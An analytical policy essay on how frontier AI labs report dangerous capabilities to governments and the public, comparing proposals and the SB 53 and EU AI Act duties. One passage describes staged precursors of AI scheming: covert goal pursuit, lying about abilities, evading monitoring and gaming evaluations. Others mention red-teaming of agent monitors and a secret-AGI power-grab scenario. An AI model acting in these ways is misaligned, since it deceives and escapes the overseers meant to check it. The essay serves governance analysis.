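Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to help the government obtain what it needed for national defence. Section 705 lets the president collect information needed to administer the act, including to study whether American industry can support national defence. Biden relied on this power because Congress had passed no law on frontier AI.

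Many Republicans thought President Biden had abused the Defense Production Act. At the House Oversight Committee's March 2024 hearing, *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the country had no shortage of AI, so there was no supply threat for the act to address. He said Section 4.2 would generate sensitive paperwork without increasing production of anything else. He also argued that a president could not use the act to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills. Twenty state attorneys general had also written to the Commerce Department that the order was meant to regulate technology, not encourage production.

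Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the legal objections were weak. Congress had widened the act's definition of national defence to include, for example, protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had used the act for purposes far from weapons production, including supplying natural gas to California in 2000–2001, and BIS had surveyed the AI industry under it in 1994. Bullock quotes Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who wrote of section 705 that "the authority it presents is strong", though Baker also expected a fight over using it on AI companies.

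I find Bullock more persuasive on the text, because a power to study an industry does not depend on a shortage, and a study need not raise output. His case is weaker on precedent because, as he acknowledges, earlier surveys were mostly one-off studies, while the proposed rule would have run indefinitely. Democrats at the hearing answered the argument about Congress by pointing out how little it was doing. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, noted that Congress had passed only 31 laws, half of them naming post offices. That inaction may explain why Biden acted, but it does not give a president new legal powers.

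No court settled the question. Bullock thought only the companies that had to report could probably sue. None of the labs that commented on the rule objected to compulsory reporting in principle. Bullock expected the requirement to last unless the next administration scrapped it, which it did. The requirement also relied on the act's power to survey industry, and Kendler told senators that this power would expire if they did not renew it before 30 September 2025.

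### Burden and security

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called the proposed requirements burdensome and a threat to innovation and proprietary information. BIS estimated that the work would take all the new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. That is roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. Even if the work took ten times as long, firms able to afford a 10^26 training run could manage it. The open-ended questions are a better reason for complaint, since a company could not know in advance what BIS would ask. According to Bullock, OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only for standardised information relevant to national security.

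Security was a more serious worry, because a ban on publication does not stop hackers. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the March hearing, warned that a list of the country's AI clusters would give foreign spies a list of targets. She pointed out that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email the year before. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on storing it. Kendler's testimony added to the worry, since her staff handled export licences on a system from 2006 and the bureau's budget had stayed at $191 million for two years. She did not say whether the AI reports went into the same system, but she was asking Congress for money to modernise the bureau's computers and for authority to bring in technical experts.

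### Computation as a stand-in for ability

A compute threshold allows notice before training starts and doesn't require officials to agree on a test of danger. BIS's main defence of the threshold was that it exempts small firms. The EU's AI Act also uses computation to trigger notification.

But the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to which abilities a model will have. The order partly allowed for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models. BIS's proposal counted only computation used in training. The day after it was published, OpenAI released o1-preview, and part of that model's improvement came from computation it used while answering questions. A fixed threshold also becomes a worse guide as researchers learn to get more ability from the same computation, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations might later do what once required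 more. The order required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, which would have helped if officials could keep up.

The compute threshold did less harm as a way of choosing which companies to question than it would have as a test of danger. Once a company had reported one large run, BIS could ask it about much else, arguably including smaller models that met the order's definition. A lab that stayed below the threshold and owned no large cluster would not have had to report anything, however dangerous its model. A capability threshold, like the one in the June 2026 executive order, could cover that lab, but only after someone had tested the model. BIS could have kept the compute threshold to identify companies early and required those companies to report dangerous test results within days. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) recommended something close to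 this, with developers reporting precursory capabilities as soon as they found them in their own tests.

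## Proposals for confidential reports and for public notice

President Biden's order had companies report to the government in confidence, and most researchers who have designed reporting schemes since 2023 would keep the reports confidential. In 2024 Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that labs tell the public. Both groups think outsiders learn about new abilities too late. They disagree about whom it is safe to tell, and about whether telling only a few officials is any better than telling no one outside the lab.

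### Who would read the reports

The simplest confidential scheme appeared in mid-2023, the same week that three leading labs promised the British government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed it in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a post on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They doubted that access alone would give officials enough foresight, so they suggested a voluntary pilot in which labs would send "training run reports" to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Each report would give the model's test results and the amount, type and location of the computing power used. The lab would send a first version before training, then fuller ones during training and before and after deployment. Ideally, officials would get a month's notice of both training and deployment.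 A policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports and advise regulators, standards bodies and security advisers.

For the imaginary model in the opening section, which began training in January, the office would hear in early December that a large run was coming. The report before deployment would arrive around week 16 if "deployment" means the first outside access, or around week 24, a month after the lab had announced the model publicly, if it means general release. Officials would learn about the surprising hacking score from week 9 only through the reports during training, and Mulani and Whittlestone wrote only that these should come periodically.

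They also worried that labs might avoid tests that could produce bad news, and suggested giving labs assurances about how officials could use the results. Kolt and colleagues had the same worry about a legal duty to disclose, and proposed a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability arising from their own reports.

Kolt and colleagues' main contribution was to divide the information by recipient. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, and they took commercial secrets seriously in designing their scheme.

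| Information | Government | Other labs in the scheme | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment: current and planned training runs, methods, computation, uses | Yes | No | No |
| Risks and harms: safety test results, accidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigations: safeguards, security standards, staff and customer screening | Yes | Yes | Yes |

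Under this scheme, a lab whose model learned to find serious software flaws would tell its competitors as well as the government, but not how it had trained the model. Only labs that contribute reports would receive any, which would give each lab a reason to join. Labs could also pay a deposit at the start and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith.

Kolt and colleagues admit that the line between the categories is hard to draw. In their biology example, the results of a test of whether a model can design experiments go to the government alone, while the results of a test of whether it can help someone synthesise a dangerous pathogen go to all three groups. A lab could reasonably put many results in either category. They also leave open whether a report should come a set number of days before release or when a model crosses a threshold.

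*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) deals more with what happens after a report arrives. Its proposal draws on 66 expert interviews and on the way security researchers privately report software flaws. A "finder", usually the lab but possibly an outside tester, reports a dangerous ability to a "coordinator", preferably a US government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", who can act on them. For a biological danger, the defender might be the health department or a company that makes DNA. For a model that escapes control, it might be the lab itself.

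The paper includes a hypothetical case that looks prescient after 2026. Partway through training, a lab finds that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator passes the lab's report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which repeats the test, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the lab tightens its security. Federal agencies then work with the lab to find flaws across several industries using the model, and the owners of the affected systems patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and uses it in an attack that achieves very little.

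This story ends well because an attacker needs a year to get the same ability, and the date of the public announcement hardly matters. If the hostile state were only three months behind, the agency would have to repeat the test, warn the owners and get most of the patches installed in that time. A government could do that only if it had already decided who was responsible for what, which is why, under the proposal, the president or Congress would name lead agencies in advance.

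Interviewees also gave reasons other than trade secrets for not reporting. A person who prompts a model to work out classified nuclear information might break the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, and in some cases merely checking that a model has an illegal ability could be a crime. But if definitions are vague, companies that fear punishment for staying silent may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator with reports.

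### Reporting an ability in stages

Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, begin with how late information was arriving in 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 but did not publish its system card, which included the safety test results, until 8 August. Pistillo and Stix wanted officials to hear about a capability while it was still developing, so they needed a way to describe one that was only partly developed.

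Pistillo and Stix propose breaking each dangerous ability into the simpler skills it requires. To rob a bank vault, for example, a burglar must be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools, which takes good hand-eye coordination. Many harmless people have good coordination but fewer can pick a lock, so an observer has more reason to pay attention when someone learns to do it. Pistillo and Stix call these skills precursory capabilities and arrange them in coloured zones that darken towards a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

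Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The table covers one part of scheming, the ability to pursue a goal in secret. The middle column condenses their descriptions, and the test results are imaginary.

| Zone | What the model can do | What a tester might see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason that other people can affect it and that oversight may apply to it | It mentions that a supervisor could change its instructions |
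| 2 | Reason about having different goals from other people, and about pursuing them covertly | It lists hiding part of a plan as one option |
| 3 | Reason that it is less likely to succeed if people discover its goal | It explains that the supervisor would stop the plan after seeing it |
| 4 | Achieve a goal covertly and lie about its abilities | It finishes a hidden task while the tester reads only its answers |
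| 5 | Do this under strong oversight | It finishes the task while a second system checks each step |
| 6 (red) | Game evaluations without anyone noticing | Nothing unusual |

A lab would report each step to an AI safety institute as soon as its own tests found it. Officials would have several warnings before zone 6, where on this account testing stops working. The last row gives the best argument for the scheme. From zone 4 onwards a model can deliberately do badly on a test, so the evidence gets less reliable as it becomes more important. A lab that waits for proof of the final ability may therefore never get it.

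The early zones have the opposite weakness. Models that can describe their own situation are no longer unusual, and an institute that received a report each time a model did so would soon stop reading them. The most useful reports would probably come from around zones 3 and 4. The order of the steps is also uncertain. Pistillo and Stix offer their figure only as an illustration and expect a fuller version to look more like a network than a line. Labs would first have to agree on that network, but in 2024 Anthropic listed eight precursors of an AI system that can operate on its own, OpenAI listed seven and Google DeepMind two.

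Pistillo and Stix chose the institutes as recipients partly because most of them cannot punish anyone, so a lab has less to fear from telling them about an alarming result than from telling a regulator. The EU's AI Office is both a scientific body and a regulator. They suggest that it either put an internal wall between its scientists and its enforcers or offer leniency like that of EU cartel law, where the first company to supply enough evidence escapes a fine. Security would become stricter with each zone. An institute could handle early reports as ordinary commercial secrets and classify later ones, and might eventually deal only with lab employees who had security clearances. Institutes in different countries would warn one another, as long as the recipient could keep the information safe.

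All these schemes assume that officials have time to read a report before the next one makes it obsolete. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if AI systems take over much of AI research and progress speeds up. Its recommendations came out of a two-day workshop of 20 people, and its co-authors include researchers at Tsinghua University, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Lab. It recommends that labs "rapidly disclose to their home governments" any potentially catastrophic risk that arises or grows because of AI-accelerated research. American labs would report to the US government and Chinese labs to the Chinese government, but neither government would have to tell the other.

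Clymer and colleagues say labs should be ready to tell governments rapidly about new capabilities before AI agents can improve very quickly to catastrophic abilities. They define this as the point at which agents could, within about a year, become able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would need help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills, and less than 100 times the computation that leading labs use for training. Clymer and colleagues doubt that this is certain to happen, and they call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They don't say how many days "rapidly" means, though a bill now before Congress would allow seven. They point out that under the voluntary testing agreements of the time, government institutes tested models only before outside release and could not track what labs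 used internally. They suggest continuous testing of internal models, interviews with technical staff, and perhaps new legal powers to intervene quickly.

### Telling the public

When Ball and Kokotajlo published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME in October 2024, they still disagreed about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor had vetoed the month before. Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI before leaving to run the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

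The first of their four proposals is that a lab notify the public when it first observes that a model has reached "a novel and major capability", as measured by the lab's own safety plan. The lab would disclose only that the model has the capability, not the method behind it. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement instead, in which case the lab's name could stay secret. The government could require this by law, or companies could promise to do it.

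Such a notice might be one sentence long: "An American lab has a model that can find and exploit serious software flaws without human help." The public would learn this about the imaginary model between week 9 and week 15 instead of in week 20.

No one could judge from a single sentence whether the lab was being careful. The other three measures would help somewhat. Labs would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They would also publish, with trade secrets removed, their safety cases, which are arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe. The law would protect employees who report violations or extreme risks. None of the measures would require labs to get an official's approval.

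The six proposals answer the report's four questions in quite different ways.

| Proposal | Trigger | Timing | Recipient | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulani and Whittlestone | Training or deployment of an especially large or general model | Ideally a month before each, with updates | One British office | Advise other parts of government |
| Kolt and colleagues | Left open | Left open | Government, participating labs, chosen experts | Write rules, propose tests, improve safeguards |
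| *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* | Evidence of a dangerous ability | As long as possible before publicity | A US coordinator, then defenders | Repeat the tests, patch, prepare |
| Pistillo and Stix | A precursory capability | As soon as the lab finds it | AI safety institutes | Track progress, warn other institutes |
| Clymer and colleagues | A catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research | "Rapidly" | The lab's home government | Respond, perhaps under new powers |
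| Ball and Kokotajlo, in TIME | A major new capability under the lab's own plan | When the lab first observes it | Everyone | Anything lawful |

### Is secret knowledge a dangerous concentration of power?

Ball and Kokotajlo had a practical reason for involving the public. AI companies say they want democratic decisions about AI, but voters who do not know what labs are building may support foolish laws or oppose necessary ones. They also had a constitutional reason. They feared that knowledge of world-changing systems might stay inside the companies and "perhaps, the upper echelon of the American government", an imbalance of power they thought incompatible with a republic. If they are right, confidential reporting could worsen that imbalance, because it informs a few powerful officials without informing the public.

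Kokotajlo gave the argument in full in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He supposes that a company builds AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work. Its leaders fear a backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown, so they hide the system for some months and use it to build better ones. Only a few dozen people know about it. They tell the White House, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it, but one already involved would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. This small group then decides whether the AI is safe and whose orders it follows. Its members could use the AI to seize power. They could also be ordinary people who fear prosecution for earlier recklessness and ask the AI how to avoid it.

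The danger of secrecy depends largely on how fast AI improves. A few months of secrecy give nobody control of the country if AI improves at an ordinary pace, because competitors catch up. But if AI can do AI research, the same few months might produce a lead that no one could close. A July 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by an author who works at METR, also describes how a small lead could very quickly become overwhelming. People who expect slower progress have much less reason to worry about a delay of weeks.

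Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that labs typically announced a new ability three to nine months after it first existed. GPT-4's gap of seven months falls within that range, while Claude Mythos Preview's gap of one month is shorter. But his argument is about a future system that its owners would have far more reason to hide, so the recent shorter gap is only weak evidence against it.

A more serious difficulty is that a public notice would not change who controls the model. The same few dozen people would still have the only copy and decide what it is used for. The notice would let journalists, judges and members of Congress start asking questions, but whether they got answers would depend on subpoenas, safety cases and employees willing to talk.

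A partial test came in 2026, when the White House intervened in the deployment of Mythos after Anthropic announced it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no fixed thresholds for doing so, and quotes Ball calling the arrangement "informal" and "highly improvised" licensing. That supports the fear that officials who know about a powerful model will make up the rules as they go. It gives less support to the idea that public notice would prevent this, since the public already knew that Mythos existed. Publicity had some value because it allowed Ball and others to criticise the White House's actions, but it did not create the missing legal authority or thresholds.

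Other remedies would widen access to the information without making it public. A statute could require each confidential report to go to bipartisan congressional committees, so that no president controlled the information alone. Kolt and colleagues propose showing test results to outside experts. Neither measure would satisfy someone who believes that voters have a right to know, but each would inform people outside the small group that Kokotajlo describes. His argument is strong against indefinite secrecy within one company and one branch of government, but much weaker against a month of confidentiality in which several institutions can see the report.

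### What rivals would learn

Public notices also reach competitors and foreign governments, so Pistillo and Stix recommend classified channels. They worry that details of a dangerous ability could help others acquire it, and that labs that learn they are behind may skip safety work to catch up. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* raises a similar concern about disclosing even how a lab uses its computing power. If a lab reveals that it has moved much of that power to internal use, competitors may guess that its models are speeding up its research and feel they must do the same.

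Ball and Kokotajlo would withhold the method, which removes most of the danger of copying. But knowing that another lab has succeeded can still be valuable, because researchers often don't know whether an approach will work at all. A lab that hears of someone else's success can put more people on the problem and raise money more easily.

OpenAI's Q-Star project gives some idea of the size of this effect. In November 2023, Reuters reported the capability without the method, much as a public notice might. Competitors had ten months of warning but did not beat o1 to market, though they copied its basic idea soon after its release. Knowing about the capability therefore seems to have helped them less than seeing the product did. But this is only one case, and the Reuters report was a rumour that many people doubted. An official notice would have been more convincing, and nobody outside the other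 labs knows how much work the rumour prompted.

Kokotajlo used to think announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he thought they would be racing about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out whether or not the American public was told. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

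The comparison works well for foreign spies, and it weakens the case for secrecy if the main people kept uninformed are one's own legislators. It applies less well to the race between American labs, which do not have Soviet-style spy networks inside one another, although their employees gossip and change jobs. "Racing as hard as they can" also doesn't account for the direction of the work, since a company already working at full speed can still learn from a notice that it has been working on the wrong thing.

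The harm from a public notice probably depends a lot on the ability it describes. If people learn that an unnamed lab has a model that finds software flaws, criminals still can't use that model, but hospitals and banks have a reason to install patches sooner. A notice that a model can do the work of a lab's own researchers would help competitors far more, and the public could take no similar precaution. But this is the ability that worries Kokotajlo most, so exempting it would remove the notices he most wants.

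Confidential schemes do not necessarily keep a lab's information from its competitors either. Kolt and colleagues propose giving participating competitors a lab's test results. Those competitors would learn more from the results than from the one-sentence announcement that Ball and Kokotajlo propose.

### Anonymity and self-defined milestones

Withholding the lab's name would not hide its identity for long, because only a handful of labs train the most capable models. If there were five, and the AI Safety Institute announced that one of them had reached a milestone, reporters would call all five. Four would deny it, and the fifth would give itself away by declining to comment. Even if everyone stayed silent, the lab would reveal itself a few weeks later when it released a model with the same ability. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may also be able to identify a lab from the kind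 of tests it ran. They recommend anonymity for reports that go to other labs and to outside experts, but think a government with good security should have the names.

For a few weeks, anonymity might still discourage thieves from concentrating on one company and spare that company some calls from worried customers. But Ball and Kokotajlo offered it only as an option, and their proposal would achieve most of its purpose without it. A lab that would agree to the notice only if nobody could ever identify it should probably refuse.

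Letting each lab measure milestones against its own safety plan is a bigger weakness. A company could set its thresholds high or leave out an awkward category. A careful company with low thresholds would have to make more announcements than a careless one, and so might look more dangerous. No plan would include an ability that nobody expected. The proposal also does not make clear whether a milestone still counts as "novel", and must be announced, when a second lab reaches it.

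The companies' plans differed in 2024. Pistillo and Stix found that Anthropic promised in its plan to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level provided. Google DeepMind was exploring alerts to "relevant stakeholder bodies". OpenAI's plan had no provision for notifying the government.

One reply is that the alternative was no rule at all, since officials had no agreed list of dangerous abilities in 2024 and would have needed years to write one. Companies already had their own plans, in words their testers understood, and labs had published theirs, so critics could at least point to a threshold that looked too generous. This reply was stronger in 2024 than it would be for a permanent system. Pistillo and Stix's common zones would stop companies from choosing their own definitions, as would the shared reporting language that *Coordinated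 Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* asks labs and NIST to develop. Either would also need a duty to report a serious surprise that fits no category.

Reporting rules, whether confidential or public, don't help if a company doesn't test for the capabilities they cover. A company that runs no biological tests, for example, will never observe a biological milestone to report. Safe harbours make testing less risky for the company, but only a duty to test would ensure that it happens.

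### Combining the two

The two designs are compatible in principle, because voters have no use for most of the information that defenders need. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends short public summaries, with sensitive details going to regulators or auditors under confidentiality agreements. Some facts would go to auditors first and to the public after a short delay. Labs would publish internal models' scores on a few standard tests after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. For sharing between governments, Pistillo and Stix propose a similar method that intelligence agencies use, called a "tearline". It marks off the part of a secret report that a wider group can read, which includes enough detail to act on but no sources or methods. Ball and Kokotajlo's notice would serve roughly the same purpose for the public.

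The order of the confidential report and the public notice would matter. Suppose the lab in the opening example reports its hacking score in confidence in week 9. The testing agency examines the model, the lab confirms the ability in week 15, and a rule requires a public notice 30 days later. Defenders have about ten weeks to patch before the notice comes out in week 19, one week before the lab would have announced the model anyway. Under any design, a shorter delay gives the public more warning but leaves defenders less time to patch.

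The public notice would matter much more for a model that the lab never intended to announce, because week 19 would be the first and perhaps only time the public heard of it. The delay would therefore have to end automatically. If officials could extend it at will, they could turn a combined system back into a secret one, and would be most tempted to do so with the models that Ball and Kokotajlo worry about. A court or a congressional committee could decide on extensions instead.

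Recent experience suggests that confidential reporting will not work smoothly. The METR employee who writes for Planned Obsolescence spent months collecting private information from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify each question in advance by tying it to that risk, and could not ask for a full description of how a company trains its models. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had sent, and when outside colleagues could join in, they raised many points that the group had not considered.

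People with confidential access can still find things that no public notice would reveal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes how Anthropic let David Rein of METR spend three weeks attacking some of the systems it uses to monitor its own AI agents, and how he discovered several new weaknesses. Planned Obsolescence appears to describe the same exercise, in which one employee had to avoid giving anything away in meetings with his manager for three weeks. Secrecy was a condition of access, so nobody at METR could check his reasoning during that time.

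### What Ball and Kokotajlo have said since

Kokotajlo has come to favour much more openness. In his 2025 essay he still recommended the TIME proposals, but he wanted companies to go much further. Once their models passed agreed scores, companies would keep a public leaderboard of their best internal results. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model they were using internally, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thought the extra scrutiny was worth it.

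In July 2026 his group published Plan A, which proposes that the United States and China jointly regulate and slow down frontier AI. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he says the plan's first principle is buying time and its second is "total research transparency". Planned Obsolescence explains this as letting anyone see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. Finished models and customers' data would stay protected.

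Total transparency under a treaty abandons the central compromise of 2024, under which labs would disclose a new capability but keep the method secret. It also answers the objection about rivals in a new way. If every method is public, a lab gains little by racing to discover one, and the treaty limits what competitors can do with what they learn. Without the treaty, a country that adopted total transparency alone would be giving its methods away. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that the plan would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. It favors such a system but expects the world to settle for outside audits.

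Since 2024, Ball has taken jobs at both of the institutions he once worried about. At the White House, he was the main staff author of the 2025 AI Action Plan, and in June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a policy team. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, recorded just before he started, he says that the public "has a right to know" what is happening at the frontier. He objected to that summer's executive order because intelligence agencies would run its early tests and classify most of the details. Officials might then restrict models that the public had never heard of, under standards that outsiders could not read.

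By then his argument had become more practical. He compared a society to a computer with many processors, because millions of people work out how to deal with a new capability at the same time. He argued that a small group of busy officials, most of whom know little about AI, would do this worse. He estimated that about 20 people were building the American system and that 15 of them lacked much background in AI. These are his impressions, but they fit Kolt and colleagues' warning that governments would need time to learn to use what labs told them.

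Ball joined OpenAI partly because he felt he could no longer do his best work without information that only labs have. He also expects labs to make many of their most important decisions, including how to use new models internally, before any public release. Ball had worked in the White House and followed AI full time. If even he felt this uninformed, the information gap he and Kokotajlo described in 2024 has not closed.

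Similar ideas have also appeared elsewhere. In August 2026, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarised 23 proposals for governments facing AI systems that automate AI research. Some would make that research more transparent, while others would improve the state's ability to understand and respond to it.

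## California and EU duties to report on unreleased models

California and the European Union have each made part of these proposals law. Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have had to send a California state office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The EU's AI Act requires developers to tell the European Commission that a very large model is coming, and a code of practice under the act adds a detailed report when the model is released. Because California's summaries are due on a regular schedule rather than at release, state officials and the Commission can know quite different things about the same model.

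### What California receives

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its strictest duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have at least begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

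Every three months, such a company must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

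The act does not say what a summary must contain. A company need not list its tests, give scores or even name the model. The word "any" also arguably means that a company that has assessed nothing has nothing to summarise. This loophole is limited, because large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they assess the risks of internal use. Anthropic's framework for this purpose covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, so its summaries presumably cover the same subjects, though a company with a less extensive framework could send less.

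The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public and set a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the final version, a company that sends no summary, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. It is a far smaller share for the leading labs.

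The sharing provision lets the Attorney General and the emergency office pass reports of critical safety incidents and warnings from employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It does not list internal-use summaries. Kwon and Casper describe the provision as covering reports in general, which the text does not support. No clause expressly forbids the emergency office to show a summary to CAISI, the federal testing office, but a cautious official could cite the missing permission and the need-to-know rule as reasons to refuse. The emergency office's annual report to legislators, which starts in 2027, will cover only incidents, so they may not even learn how many summaries arrived.

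The office can do little with a summary. The act requires it to review companies' incident reports but not their summaries. It gives officials no power to demand the assessment behind a summary, test the model or delay its release. The federal rule proposed in 2024 would at least have required companies to answer officials' questions.

Employees responsible for managing critical risks may also warn the Attorney General or a federal authority at any time if they have reasonable cause to think the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The act forbids the company to punish them for doing so. The Assembly's amendments removed contractors from this protection.

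### What the Commission receives

The AI Act's compute threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. The act presumes that a general-purpose model above that level has "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. According to one of the act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles), developers can usually know this before training ends because they buy computing power well in advance.

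The EU notice can arrive earlier than anything California gets, but it contains much less. The company has to show that its model meets the threshold, which it can do without mentioning hacking or biology. It may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

Companies provide the details later, under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which they sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office two main documents. One is a safety framework, which Kwon and Casper note is only a "high-level description" of the company's processes. The other is a model report, which gives test results and describes what the model can do. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one at once.

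Signatories must update a model report when the model's abilities change materially. The code's examples include giving the model more tools or more computation to use while answering. But the company decides which changes are material, and a long series of small changes might never qualify.

| Duty | Trigger | Timing | Recipient | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 summary | An assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | Not stated |
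| AI Act notification | Training computation above 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of the threshold being met or known to be coming | European Commission | Classify and supervise the model |
| Code of Practice model report | Placing a model on the market | By that date, with a short grace period | The Commission's AI Office | Check compliance, demand more, enforce |

The Commission's enforcement powers are much stronger than California's. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But to use these powers well, officials need to know that a model exists and roughly what is worrying about it.

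### The research exemption

It is unsettled whether the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act cover a model while a company is using it only internally. The Act excludes research, testing and development that happen before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. A lab could argue that everything its staff do with an unreleased model is development, because the product does not exist yet.

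Kwon and Casper, drawing on a legal analysis by Pistillo, think this interprets the exclusion too broadly. The act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the company's own use. On their reading, a system that employees rely on for real work is already in service, so the exclusion for earlier testing no longer applies.

That argument works for AI systems, but the duties described above concern models, and the act applies to a model when a company places it on the market. Kwon and Casper extend the argument to models by citing recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Labs nearly always do this with internal models, because a model without tools or access to the company's code is not much use to its engineers. A separate exemption covers systems built solely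 for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think it applies to something like a model made for a safety experiment, but not to an assistant that speeds up work on the next commercial product.

The other side can also cite recital 97, which later says that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk, which are the models in dispute here, should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but cannot override its articles, so this passage is unlikely to decide the matter alone.

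The case for coverage is fairly good when a model writes code for products the lab already sells, because that work looks essential to serving customers. It is weaker when a model only runs experiments to help train its successor, even though automated AI research is one of the internal uses that worry people most. Kwon and Casper accept that the key boundaries are untested.

Their argument is also limited by geography, because it applies only to systems that a company deploys internally in the EU. A lab whose engineers all work in San Francisco may not have put anything into service in the EU, and one with a European office might avoid the duty by keeping the model off that office's computers.

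### One model under both laws

Suppose a lab has its headquarters in San Francisco and some engineers in Dublin. It has signed the EU code and sends California a summary at the end of each quarter. On 1 September it commits to a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds. Staff in both cities start using the finished model on 5 January. On 10 April, after some further training, the lab's testers find that the model can break into well-defended networks. Customers get the model on 5 June.

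| Date | Event at the lab | What California's office learns | What the AI Office learns if internal use is exempt | What it learns if internal use is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Commits to the training run | Nothing | By 15 September, that a large model is coming | The same |
| 5 January | Internal use begins | Nothing | Nothing | Test results, in a model report |
| 31 March | Quarterly summary is due | The lab's view of internal risk so far | Nothing | Nothing new |
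| 10 April | Testers find the hacking ability | Nothing | Nothing | The ability, once the lab updates its report |
| 5 June | Release | What the public learns | The ability, in a model report | Little new |
| 30 June | Quarterly summary is due | The ability, as a risk of internal use | Nothing new | Nothing new |

If the lab is right that the research exemption covers internal use, the AI Office will therefore learn what the model can do five months later than it otherwise would. For most of the winter and spring, European officials will know only that a large model exists.

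California's office does badly for a different reason, the timing of its summaries. The lab made its discovery ten days after sending one, so the next comes 81 days after the discovery. SB 53 requires a public report when the model is released, 56 days after the discovery, so the office has probably already read about the ability there, and its confidential access would have given it no advance notice.

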